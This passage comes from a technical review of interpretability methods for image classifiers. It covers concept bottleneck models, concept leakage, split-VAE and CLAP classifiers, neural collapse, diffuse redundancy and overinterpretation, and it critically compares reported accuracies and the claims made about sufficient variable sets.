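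Removing groups of variables has had mixed results. Joseph and colleagues looked for SAE variables that were more active on images with a misleading cue than on images without it, and set them all to zero. One cue was text written on the picture, such as the word "tiger" across a photograph of something else. Removing 495 of 49,152 variables raised accuracy on three collections of these images from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 percentage points.

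On Waterbirds, the same approach helped little. CLIP classified 22.4% of images correctly in its worst combination of bird and background, and removing background variables from the best single layer raised this to 24.6%. Allowing accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4% raised it to 36.6%. Most of the errors remained, even though the procedure chose variables by association and then tested them by removal. Information about the background may reach the output through variables that the association step missed, or later layers may recover it from what was left.

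## Classifiers built to decide from a few variables

One way to stop discarded information from reaching the output by another route is to build a classifier whose prediction head receives only the chosen variables. If v_S(x) is the retained set for image x, the classifier is

f(x) = g(v_S(x)).

The head computes its output only from v_S, so changing any other variable while v_S stays fixed can't change the output. The retained set is therefore sufficient by construction.

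This is true of the new classifier, which may differ from the network it was meant to replace. The part that computes v_S from the pixels is usually still a deep network and just as hard to follow. The design's usefulness therefore depends on how accurate the new classifier is and whether each variable carries only the property people take it to represent.

### Splitting the latent vector of a plant-disease VAE

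Habaragamuwa and colleagues split the latent vector of their VAE into two parts. One part is meant to hold properties that distinguish the classes, such as brown patches, and the other holds whatever else the decoder needs to redraw the leaf. The decoder receives both parts, but the classifier receives only the first.

An adversary enforces the split. This is a small network that learns to predict the leaf's class from the part that should hold no class information. The encoder incurs a penalty whenever the adversary succeeds, so training gradually moves class information out of that part. A supporting classifier, with less influence on training, rewards the encoder for putting class information in the other part. The full loss is

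L = L_rec + α L_feat + ε₁ L_adv + ε₂ L_sup + β TC + γ DKL.

L_rec is the reconstruction error, and L_feat helps keep the drawings sharp by using the early layers of an existing image network. L_adv comes from the adversary, and L_sup comes from the supporting classifier. TC is the total correlation, and DKL is the dimension-wise KL divergence.

After this training, Habaragamuwa and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a final classifier on the means of the class-related variables. The final classifier is nonlinear, so it has no single weight per variable that would show which ones mattered. To explain why it labelled a leaf as diseased, they start from the leaf's latent values and move towards those of similar healthy leaves until the predicted class changes. Repeating this with random draws gives many points on either side of the decision boundary. They fit a linear classifier to 1,000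 such points and score each variable as

importance_j = w_j (a_j − b_j),

where w_j is the linear weight, and a_j and b_j are the variable's values just on the diseased and healthy sides. The decoder then redraws the leaf while the most important variable moves towards its healthy value.

The adversary removes class information from one part. Nothing directly removes irrelevant information from the other, though Habaragamuwa and colleagues expect the VAE's penalty to discourage the encoder from storing it there. Also, even if the adversary can't predict the class from the first part, a larger network might.

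With 320 latent variables and 1.5 million training steps, the system correctly classified 96.7% of grape leaves, 90.0% of apple leaves and 94.4% of potato leaves. Each set had a healthy class, plus three disease classes for grapes and apples and two for potatoes. Each class had only 30 test images, so the potato figure is 85 correct out of 90, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 98%. The paper later gives the apple accuracy as 94.4%, but no whole number of correct answers on the 120 apple images produces that figure.

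Habaragamuwa and colleagues compared the system with VGG-11, an older standard image classifier. The system's figures are lower in this comparison, apparently because they come from an earlier stage of training.

| Leaves | Test images | VGG-11 | Split VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape, four classes | 120 | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Apple, four classes | 120 | 96.7% | 88.3% |
| Potato, three classes | 90 | 98.9% | 88.9% |
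| Grape, two classes | 60 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Apple, two classes | 60 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Potato, two classes | 60 | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The two-class results differ by at most one image. With more classes, the split VAE made three more errors than VGG-11 on grapes, ten more on apples and nine more on potatoes. The apple and potato gaps are unlikely to be chance, and nobody had tuned VGG-11 for these leaves. The abstract says the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy, which fits the two-class results but not the results with more classes.

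Part of the lost accuracy comes from the penalty that separates the variables. When Habaragamuwa and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, from 125 to 1,000, the total correlation fell and the reconstruction error rose. Accuracy dropped on grapes and apples but hardly changed on potatoes. They attribute the difference to the loss of fine detail, which a stronger penalty removes first. The grape and apple diseases appear as spots and small lesions, while the potato diseases cause large lesions and colour changes that remain visible without fine detail.

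Choosing the number of latent variables involves a similar trade-off. With 20 variables, the most important ones turned a leaf from yellow to green, which is easy to see. With 320, accuracy on grapes and apples was higher and the variables tracked local changes such as lesions, but they were more correlated with one another. Accuracy on potatoes, however, fell from 93.3% with 80 variables to 88.9% with 320, possibly because of overfitting.

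In the drawings, a single variable often changed both the shape and the colour of a leaf, so the variables do not each represent a separate symptom. Some changes were too faint to see, so Habaragamuwa and colleagues also moved the ten most important variables together. In one case, moving a variable from apple rust towards healthy made the marks of another disease appear on the leaf.

### Nuisance variables and CLAP

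A simpler design leaves out the adversary and fixes in advance which latent variables the classifier receives. For handwritten digits, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, gave the classifier ten variables and left five nuisance variables for the decoder alone. Depending on the settings, accuracy was 96.6% to 98.2% on the digits, but only 71.5% to 73.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They hadn't optimised the networks for accuracy.

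They wanted to show what the classifier ignores. They encoded a digit, replaced its nuisance variables with random values, decoded the result and classified the new picture. The label should stay the same. If it changes, the nuisance variables have altered something in the picture that the classifier uses, even though the head never received them directly. Their most accurate model became less stable when they drew the random values from a much wider range than the prior allows.

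Neither design guarantees that its variables are the right ones. In *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) offer a guarantee for a method called CLAP. They assume that an image comes from core factors, which depend on the class, and style factors, which don't. On a chest X-ray, the shape of the heart might be a core factor and the type of scanner a style factor.

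CLAP uses the class labels to avoid the identifiability problem. In the earlier example, yellowing and wrinkling each had a variance of 1, and their mixtures u_1 and u_2 (the sum and the difference, each divided by √2) were just as independent as the originals. Suppose this holds for healthy leaves, but disease raises the variance of yellowing to 4 and not that of wrinkling. The covariance of the mixtures in diseased leaves is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so requiring independence within each class rules out the mixtures.

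The system has two encoders that share one decoder. One encoder receives the image and its label, which helps it find the core factors. The other receives only the image and supplies the classifier, so it works on new images without labels. Sharing the decoder forces both encoders to use the same latent variables, and a further penalty removes variables that the model doesn't need. Taeb and colleagues prove that the classifier's variables match the true core factors, apart from their order and scale, and predict the class as well as the full image does. The main assumptions are:

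- The core factors follow independent bell curves within each class, and those curves differ enough between classes.
- The style factors are independent of the class.
- There is unlimited data without noise, training finds the best solution, and the VAE has at least as many latent variables as there are true factors. A supplementary result extends part of the proof to noisy images.
- A simple classifier applied to the core factors is as accurate as any classifier could be.

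In Waterbirds, the background depends on the class, so under CLAP's definition it is a core factor, not a style factor, and recovering it would count as a success. The theorem therefore concerns how the data were generated, and someone still has to decide whether a classifier should use each factor.

Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP on three sets of artificial images whose labels they had built from known factors. CLAP recovered those factors and exceeded 99% accuracy. Recovery got worse when they supplied only one label per image instead of several, as the theory predicts. On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP reached an accuracy of 0.903, compared with 0.898 for another supervised VAE. Its variables appeared to separate heart shape from lung shape, while the other model changed them together. The true factors behind the X-rays are unknown, so only a specialist's judgement can support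 this reading of the variables. The accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a model would be if it always answered "no disease".

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses named variables from the start. It computes a score s_k(x) for each of K concepts, such as "black mask across eyes", and its head combines them:

f_r(x) = Σ_k w_kr s_k(x) + b_r,

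where f_r is the score for class r. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, trained the concept scores on images that people had labelled for each concept. A user can then see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that the model got wrong.

Labelling every concept by hand is expensive, so later developers asked language models for lists of concepts and used vision-language models such as CLIP to score them. The lists sometimes included things that no picture can show, such as "loud music", an example given in *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024). The paper's system, also called VLG-CBM, searches images for each concept using an object detector that accepts text descriptions, and drops any concept the detector never finds.

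### How a concept score can leak the class

A score can predict its concept perfectly and still contain additional information about the class. This is leakage. Suppose four bird species are equally common. Species A has bold stripes on its wings and species B has faint ones. C and D have plain wings, but shadows between C's feathers look a little like stripes. A model that gives the probability of "striped wings" might produce these scores:

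| Species | Striped wings? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.85 |
| C | no | 0.15 |
| D | no | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the stripe score correctly shows whether each bird has striped wings. That narrows the species down to two, so a classifier given only this information would be right half the time. But a linear head given the score before thresholding can identify all four species, because it can give each one the highest class score over a different range of the stripe score. Explaining a prediction as "species A, because the wings are striped" would be misleading, since B's wings are striped too.

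*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective, which requires each variable to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. In the worst case, a single variable could encode the whole image and still predict its concept. If the concept scores and the head are trained together, the head's errors can also push the scores for different species further apart.

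Leakage also interferes with corrections. Almudévar and colleagues describe a common way to correct a concept, which is to set its raw score, before conversion to a probability, to the 95th percentile of its usual values for "present" or the 5th percentile for "absent". In the bird example, the 95th percentile is the value for species A. If the model failed to detect the stripes on a bird of species B and a user corrected this, the head would wrongly predict species A even though the correction was accurate.

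Rounding every score to 0 or 1 solves the problem in this example but reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. With more concepts, rounding doesn't fully solve it, because eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, whatever the concepts are called. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that rounded concepts still leak, though less than unrounded ones.

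### Why random concepts can be accurate

Srivastava and colleagues proved that a large enough set of concepts can preserve the original classifier's accuracy even if the concepts are meaningless. Take a representation z of d numbers and multiply it by a matrix of random numbers to get k "concepts". For any linear score w · z + b that an original head might compute, a new linear head that receives only the random concepts can approximate it with an expected squared error of at most

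λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d.

Here λ_max is the largest variance of z in any direction. Each random concept is a different weighted sum of the d components of z. With d concepts, the head has d equations in d unknowns, so it can recover z and reproduce the original score exactly. With d/2 concepts, the error bound is half its value with no concepts.

The result matters in practice because CBMs for ImageNet often have thousands of concepts, while a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 numbers. High accuracy from such a CBM is therefore not evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

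The proof allows the head to use every concept, but Srivastava and colleagues also tested heads with an average of five concepts per class. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, a ResNet-18 network with 512 random concepts still reached 68.9% accuracy. Under the same limit, LF-CBM, an earlier system that takes its concepts from a language model, reached 53.5%, and VLG-CBM reached 75.8%. With CLIP in place of ResNet-18, random concepts reached only 25.4%, compared with 60.4% for VLG-CBM.

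The difference is probably because the ResNet-18 already separates the species well, so a random direction can tell many of them apart by chance. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, five random concepts per class gave 41.5% accuracy with a ResNet-50, while VLG-CBM gave 73.2%. Random concepts are therefore a useful baseline, but their accuracy depends heavily on the network and the dataset.

### Counting the concepts behind a decision

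Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero head weights per class. A head with 12 non-zero weights spread over three classes has an NEC of 4. They usually set the NEC to 5, which leaves few enough weights for a person to inspect.

Displaying only the five largest weights of a denser head can leave out much of what decides its predictions. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class. This changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, which they had trained at an NEC of 5, but 49% for LF-CBM and between 81% and 98% for two other CBMs with no limit on the NEC.

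A given NEC allows a smaller vocabulary when there are fewer classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts, yet images of one class may look very different, like pineapples in a field and peeled pineapples. De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts per decision. For image i and class r, concept k contributes |s_k w_kr|, the absolute value of its score times its weight. For each image and class, they find the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share τ of the total, with τ set to 0.95. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of this number over all images and classes.

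One example is a photograph of a great grey shrike. The contributions to the correct class were 4.64 for a black mask across the eyes, 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for a light grey body with black wings. The other 273 concepts added nothing at two decimal places, so the total is 8.52, and 95% of that is 8.09. The top three concepts reach 7.99 and the top four reach 8.29, so the count for this decision is 4. With τ = 1, every concept with a non-zero weight counts, and the NCC equals the NEC.

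Both numbers are averages, so some decisions may depend on far more than five concepts. A low NEC also doesn't rule out leakage. Suppose someone names the 200 class scores of an ordinary bird classifier after random objects and calls them concepts. A head that assigns one of these to each species has an NEC of 1 and exactly the original accuracy, but its explanations are meaningless.

### Mechanistic CBM

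The concepts that a language model suggests may have little to do with what a classifier has learned. De Santis and colleagues therefore take them from the classifier itself. Their Mechanistic CBM starts with SAE variables and turns them into a new classifier:

1. Train an SAE on the original network's activations and discard variables that are rarely active.
2. Ask a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, to name each remaining variable from example images, without using the name of a class. Merge concepts whose names mean almost the same thing.
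3. Ask the same model to mark each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. Half of these activate the SAE variable and half don't. Some of the inactive images closely resemble active ones, so that the labels capture fine differences.
4. Freeze the original network and train a new layer to predict these labels from its activations.
5. Train a sparse linear head to predict the true class from the concept scores, using the elastic net penalty to reach the desired NCC.

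This produced 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for a set of skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. The table compares accuracy at an NCC of 5 with the average accuracy over six NCC levels from 5 to 30. "Best earlier CBM" is the most accurate of the systems that De Santis and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Dataset | Original network | Mechanistic CBM, NCC = 5 | Mechanistic CBM, average | Best earlier CBM, NCC = 5 |
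|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% |

At about five concepts per decision, the Mechanistic CBM loses between 3 and 7 percentage points compared with the original network, much less than the earlier systems lose. But the model as a whole still needs many variables. At an NCC of 5, its ImageNet head gives non-zero weights to 2,572 concepts, more than the 2,048 numbers in the original representation.

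De Santis and colleagues ask whether such a model can serve as an interpretable approximation of the original. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it can, because the new head learns from the true labels, and two ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of 76.2% and 72.2% could agree on anywhere from 48% to 96% of images.

The difference matters when someone reads an explanation. For one photograph of a bridegroom, the concept that contributed most to the correct answer was "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet". The Mechanistic CBM evidently uses the bride to recognise the bridegroom. This doesn't show that the original network does the same, even though the concept came from its activations.

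### Why a name is only a hypothesis

De Santis and colleagues don't attach the names directly to the SAE variables, because each name comes from a few images and may not describe everything the variable responds to. In the skin-lesion model, some concepts referred to skin tone for no clear reason. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 was misled by the highlighting that showed where each variable was active, which for these variables was the skin around the lesion.

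Training a new layer on labels for the concept's name gives the concept score a target that people can check, but the labels contain errors too. De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on bird attributes that people had already labelled. It agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time when given only the attribute's name and 69.5% when also given example images. In both cases it saw 25 images at once, as in the main procedure. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250. A single non-expert supplied each human label, so these labels are also unreliable and the model's true error rate is unknown.

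The new layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels on test images fairly well, with an average AUC between 0.81 and 0.90 on the three datasets. The labels are therefore consistent enough to learn, but they could still be wrong. The layer could also predict a label from something that merely appears alongside the concept, and De Santis and colleagues say that there is still no systematic way to check for this.

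The choice of labelling model also affects the classifier. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open-source model reduced the number of ImageNet concepts to 1,768, because many names were generic and had to be merged. Accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. The original network was the same in both cases, so its activations alone don't determine how good the resulting CBM is.

### Testing for leakage with random words

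De Santis and colleagues tested how much the concept names matter by replacing every concept for the CUB birds with a random phrase, such as "bird pizza", and repeating the labelling and training. Any accuracy that remains can't come from the meaning of the original concepts.

VLG-CBM did about as well with random phrases as with real concepts. Both versions came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of only about 1.5. This happened because the labelling procedure assigns each concept to certain species in advance and checks for it only in images of those species. If a concept can be marked present only in pictures of shrikes, detecting it is nearly the same as detecting a shrike, even if the concept is a random phrase.

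VLG-CBM's low NEC did not prevent this. Srivastava and colleagues' baseline used an untrained concept layer with random weights, so it couldn't reveal class information that entered through the training labels. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random concepts, and real concepts gave slightly higher accuracy at low NCC.

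The Mechanistic CBM did better on this test, but only when the limit was strict. Real concepts were clearly more accurate than random phrases at an NCC between 3 and 5, but the accuracies were similar at 10 or more. A user who allowed ten concepts per decision would therefore have little reason to think the names explained the model's accuracy.

The labelling model may match random phrases to crude but real visual concepts. It could, for instance, mark "bird pizza" as present for round, reddish birds. If so, the test somewhat overstates leakage. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the NCC reduces leakage without eliminating it, since random phrases still do far better than chance.

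### Measuring leakage directly

If the true concept labels are available, leakage can be expressed in bits. Makonnen and colleagues define it as

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where Y is the class, C the true concepts and Ĉ the model's concept scores. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the true concepts are known, and H(Y | Ĉ, C) is what remains once the scores are known too. In the example with four species, knowing whether the wings are striped leaves two equally likely species, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. With rounded scores it is 0.

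They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their average log loss on test data. The classifiers' probabilities have to be well calibrated, because overconfidence distorts the estimated uncertainty. On artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as expected. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity but can happen if the classifier with more inputs overfits.

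This measure can't be applied directly to a Mechanistic CBM because nobody has the true labels for its concepts. GPT-4.1's labels could be used instead, but their mistakes would affect the estimate. The random-word test needs no true labels, but it measures only a difference in accuracy and can't identify which concepts leak.

Almudévar and colleagues use a broader quantity, I(Z_j; X | C_j), which measures all the information that a concept variable Z_j carries about the image X beyond its own concept C_j, whether or not that information helps to predict the class. If a score for "striped wings" also varied with the photograph's brightness, and brightness was unrelated to species, this quantity would be positive while Makonnen and colleagues' measure would be zero. The broader quantity matters for corrections because changing the score would also change what it conveys about brightness.

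### What it costs to reduce leakage

Almudévar and colleagues propose Minimal CBMs, which include this quantity in the training objective. The training adds random noise to each concept variable and penalises its distance from a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty is proportional to

(z_j − 3)² or (z_j + 3)².

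In the bird example, the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 correspond to raw scores of about 2.9 and 1.7. The penalty is almost zero for species A and about 1.6 for species B, so training pushes both scores towards 3 and removes the difference that revealed the species. A correction is also better defined, because setting the variable to 3 means only "present". The weight of the penalty determines how strongly training pushes the scores towards their target.

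If the penalty works perfectly, the classifier can't be more accurate than the best guess from the concepts. Striped wings alone can't separate A from B, so accuracy in the example would fall to 50%, as it does with rounding. The drop in accuracy depends on how much the list of concepts leaves out, and there would be no drop if the list fully determined the class.

Changing the labelling can also lower accuracy and require more computation. VLG-CBM reached 75.8% on CUB at an NEC of 5 in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments. After De Santis and colleagues stopped tying concepts to species, it reached only 69.1% at an NCC of 5, even though that limit is slightly looser. They didn't search every ImageNet picture for every concept because it would have taken about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

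Some developers recover the lost accuracy by adding unnamed variables alongside the concepts. The classifier can then use information that the concepts leave out, but part of each decision again depends on variables that nobody has interpreted.

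## Whether a small sufficient set is the model's basis for deciding

There is a good argument that a classifier decides by a few latent variables if they reproduce its outputs, but three findings about image classifiers count against this, each for a different reason.

### The argument from sufficiency

Suppose five variables predict every output of a classifier, including its mistakes, and changing any of them changes the output by the predicted amount. Someone who knows these variables can then predict the classifier's output and knows how to change it. Knowing the other numbers in the representation would not help with either task. Those numbers are details of how the network carries out the decision, so the shorter description is preferable.

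Physicists accept explanations that use only a few variables. They explain the pressure of a gas in a sealed container by its temperature, volume and amount, without giving the position of each molecule, and heating the gas raises the pressure as predicted. If an explanation of a classifier had to include every step of the computation, the only acceptable one would be the network itself.

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) call a set of concepts complete if the model's predictions can be recovered from the concept scores, and they write that such a set "can fully explain the prediction of the underlying model". In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) look for small sets of pixels that preserve the predicted class when the rest of the image is masked.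 They write that these and related sets "reveal important information about the inner workings of the model". Definitions of an explanation often require the set to be small. For example, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) specifies that a set of pixels that explains a classification "should not contain any redundant pixels".

In their later review, Yeh and colleagues say sufficiency matters because, if the concepts are not sufficient, the model is probably using information that they don't capture. That is right, but a set of concepts can be sufficient without containing what the model uses. Suppose that in some dataset every yellow leaf is wrinkled and every wrinkled leaf is yellow. Wrinkling is then sufficient to predict the output of a classifier that uses only yellowing.

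### When the inference is valid

The inference holds if the variables can take every combination of values. Suppose the sets S and T are each sufficient for the output, and two cases agree on the variables that S and T share. Then there is a third case with the first case's values for S and the second case's values for T. It has the same output as the first, because they agree on S, and as the second, because they agree on T. The first two cases therefore have the same output, so the shared variables are sufficient by themselves. There is therefore only one smallest sufficient set, and it consists of exactly the variables that can affect the output.

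In the leaf dataset, yellowing alone and wrinkling alone are each sufficient, even though the two sets share no features. The proof fails for this dataset because the third case could be a smooth yellow leaf, which the dataset doesn't contain.

The argument from sufficiency requires evidence that the output responds when the retained variables change, and also that it stays the same when the discarded variables change and the retained ones are held fixed. StylEx's flip rates address only the first requirement, because they come only from changes to the selected coordinates. The second is hard to meet inside a network, because every latent variable depends on the same image and few of them vary freely.

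### Neural collapse

Sometimes the head does compute its scores from the small set, but the set only encodes the answer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The last-layer representations of each class gradually clustered around their average. The class averages moved to equal distances from the overall average, with the same angle between every pair, and each class's weights in the head came to point in the direction of its average. Papyan and his co-authors call this neural collapse.

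Take ten classes and subtract the overall average, so that the ten class averages m_1, …, m_10 add up to zero. Each of them is then minus the sum of the other nine, so together they span at most nine dimensions. If each has length 1 and the cosine of the angle between any two is c, then

0 = ‖m_1 + … + m_10‖² = 10 + 90c,

which gives c = −1/9. For C classes the cosine is −1/(C − 1), and the averages span C − 1 dimensions.

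If the collapse is complete, every image of class 3 has the same representation, the class average m_3. The weights for each class point along that class's average, so after rescaling, the score for class 3 is 9 and the other nine scores are each −1.

Nine variables therefore reproduce all ten scores exactly, whether the layer has 512 neurons or 2,048. Moving them from the point for cats to the point for dogs changes the output from "cat" to "dog", as predicted. But the nine variables only restate which class the network predicts. The earlier layers had already separated the cats from the dogs, so knowing that the representation was at the cat point leaves open whether the network relied on ears, fur or a sofa.

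The number nine is one less than the number of classes and doesn't depend on how many visual properties distinguish them. A fully collapsed network with 1,000 classes has 999 dimensions. A fully collapsed Waterbirds classifier, which has two classes, would have one dimension whether it relied on the bird, the background or both.

Complete collapse is a limiting case. Papyan and his co-authors measured it on training images, with equal class sizes and no random alterations. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and begins even before a network fits all its training images. The Waterbirds results from Kirichenko and colleagues show that real representations can keep much more than the class. Retraining only the head made a network rely less on the background, which would have been impossible if the representations of all predicted waterbirds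 had been identical. One can check for the problem by testing whether the retained variables still vary among images that the network assigns to the same class.

### Diffuse redundancy

A different problem arises when many small sets are sufficient. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and randomly picked 20% of the 2,048 neurons (about 410) in its last layer before the head. They trained a linear classifier on those neurons to sort CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on all the neurons, and varied little between random picks.

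If we divide the 2,048 neurons at random into five groups of about 410, each group is a random 20% of the layer and should do nearly as well as the whole. No two groups share a neuron, so they can't all be the model's one basis for deciding. A researcher who found one of them by careful screening could easily think it was special.

A few neurons can be enough to predict a model's output even when the model relies mostly on others. Suppose ten neurons each record the same property, which has a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25, and the head adds up all ten. Any two of the neurons then predict 91% of the variation in the total, even though they receive only a fifth of the head's total weight.

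Nanda and colleagues also compared random neurons with principal components, the directions in which the representation varies most. When k was above about 20% of the layer's neurons, k random neurons did about as well as the top k components. Random subsets of this size therefore seem to share most of the variation in the layer. Similarly, the less stable variables differed between SAEs trained with different seeds but lay in the same subspace.

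The amount of redundancy depends on the task. To reach at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy, the ResNet-50 classifier needed 10% of the neurons for CIFAR-10, 50% for CIFAR-100 and 80% for a set of 102 kinds of flower. Networks with a narrow last layer had less redundancy, and a version with eight neurons needed nearly all of them. When accuracy fell, most of the loss was in a few classes, so a small drop in overall accuracy can mean a large drop for some classes.

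These experiments show that the information is present in many places, but not that the original head uses any of them, because each subset got a newly trained classifier for a task the network had not learned. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) provides evidence about the original head in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experimenters set all but a random group of last-layer neurons to zero, and groups above a certain size performed about as well as complete networks of the same width. Similarly, in Wong and colleagues' Places-10 results, the original head did almost as well without its ten largest weights per class.

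### Overinterpretation

A sufficient set can also be meaningless to people. The main evidence is about pixels rather than latent variables, but the inference from "sufficient" to "used" is the same. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with full 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 images. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its predicted class until 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 per image, then gave the result to the same network.

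| Images given to the network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident when given only the selected pixels than when given the full images. Four people shown the selected pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown full images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier assigns a class with high confidence from pixels in which a person can recognise nothing.

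Similar behaviour occurred on ImageNet, where the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to stay 90% confident. These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they were concentrated on the shape of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues conclude that networks do rely on such patterns. As evidence, they report that new networks trained on only the selected pixels reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on the selected pixels of test images. The patterns are therefore not quirks of overconfident networks. But the selection used the first network's predicted class, so the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal that class. A new network could learn to recognise these positions, which might account for part of its accuracy.

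A set of pixels that can produce an answer on its own may not be what produced that answer in the original photograph. The search tries many masks and keeps those that produce the answer. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird was enough for the network to answer "ladybug". Adding ten or twenty more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both figures) changed the answer to a kind of newt, yet the network classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. The answer for the whole photograph therefore depends on more than the first set.

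The sufficient sets aren't unique. Carter and colleagues used two search methods on CIFAR-10 and found different sets of pixels, all valid at the chosen confidence level. But the sets do reflect something about the particular network. One ResNet-18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, had an accuracy of 25.8% on the same pixels, and networks of other types did little better.

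Preserving the top class is also a much weaker requirement than preserving the scores. Across three networks and three datasets, Kelly and Chockler needed about 4% of the pixels to keep the class, but about 53% for a set that matched the original confidence and whose removal changed the class. For a photograph of a washbasin, the small set gave the right class with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.60 for the full image. The argument from sufficiency should therefore rest on sets that reproduce the scores, not only the top class.

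A smaller sufficient set is not a sign of a sounder decision. Carter and colleagues found that the networks needed fewer pixels for images they misclassified than for images they got right. Averaging several networks made the sets larger and raised accuracy. Randomly dropping a fifth of the input pixels also made the sets larger. It raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images by 5 to 6 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1 to 3 points.

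### Few per image, few per class, few in all

About 51 pixels are few for one image, but the selection differs from image to image. It also takes many runs of the full network to find them, so they can't replace that network. The same ambiguity affects statements about latent variables, because "only five variables" can refer to three quantities:

- The number per image is what the NCC measures.
- The number per class, counted in non-zero weights, is what the NEC measures.
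- The number for the whole model is how many variables at least one class uses. This is the size of the retained set.

With five variables per class and 1,000 classes, the head has 5,000 non-zero weights. If no two classes share a variable, the model needs 5,000 variables. If classes can share variables, as few as 13 would be enough to give every class a different set of five, since there are 1,287 ways to choose five from 13 and only 792 ways to choose five from 12.

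Suppose instead that each class takes five variables at random from M candidates. The expected number in use is

M × [1 − (1 − 5/M)^1000].

This comes to about 1,870 of the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50 representation, and about 3,960 of the variables in an SAE with 10,240. Variables aren't chosen at random for real classes, but De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet model, with about five concepts per decision, used 2,572 concepts in all.

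A small set of active variables per image also leaves out variables that mattered because they were inactive. If a photograph of a horse activates five variables, the answer "horse" also depends on the stripe variable being inactive, because stripes would have raised the score for "zebra". A reduced model therefore has to compute the inactive variables too, to determine that they are inactive. Explaining why one class scored higher than another also requires the variables for both classes, which makes ten if each class has five and they share none.

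Reducing one of the three numbers can increase another. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the pair. This keeps the vocabulary small and the daily description short. But to describe a tree standing alone, the person needs the word for the pair plus a second word that cancels the pavement. Latent variables can involve the same trade-off, so researchers who report a small set should state which number is small.

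### Competing explanations of one model

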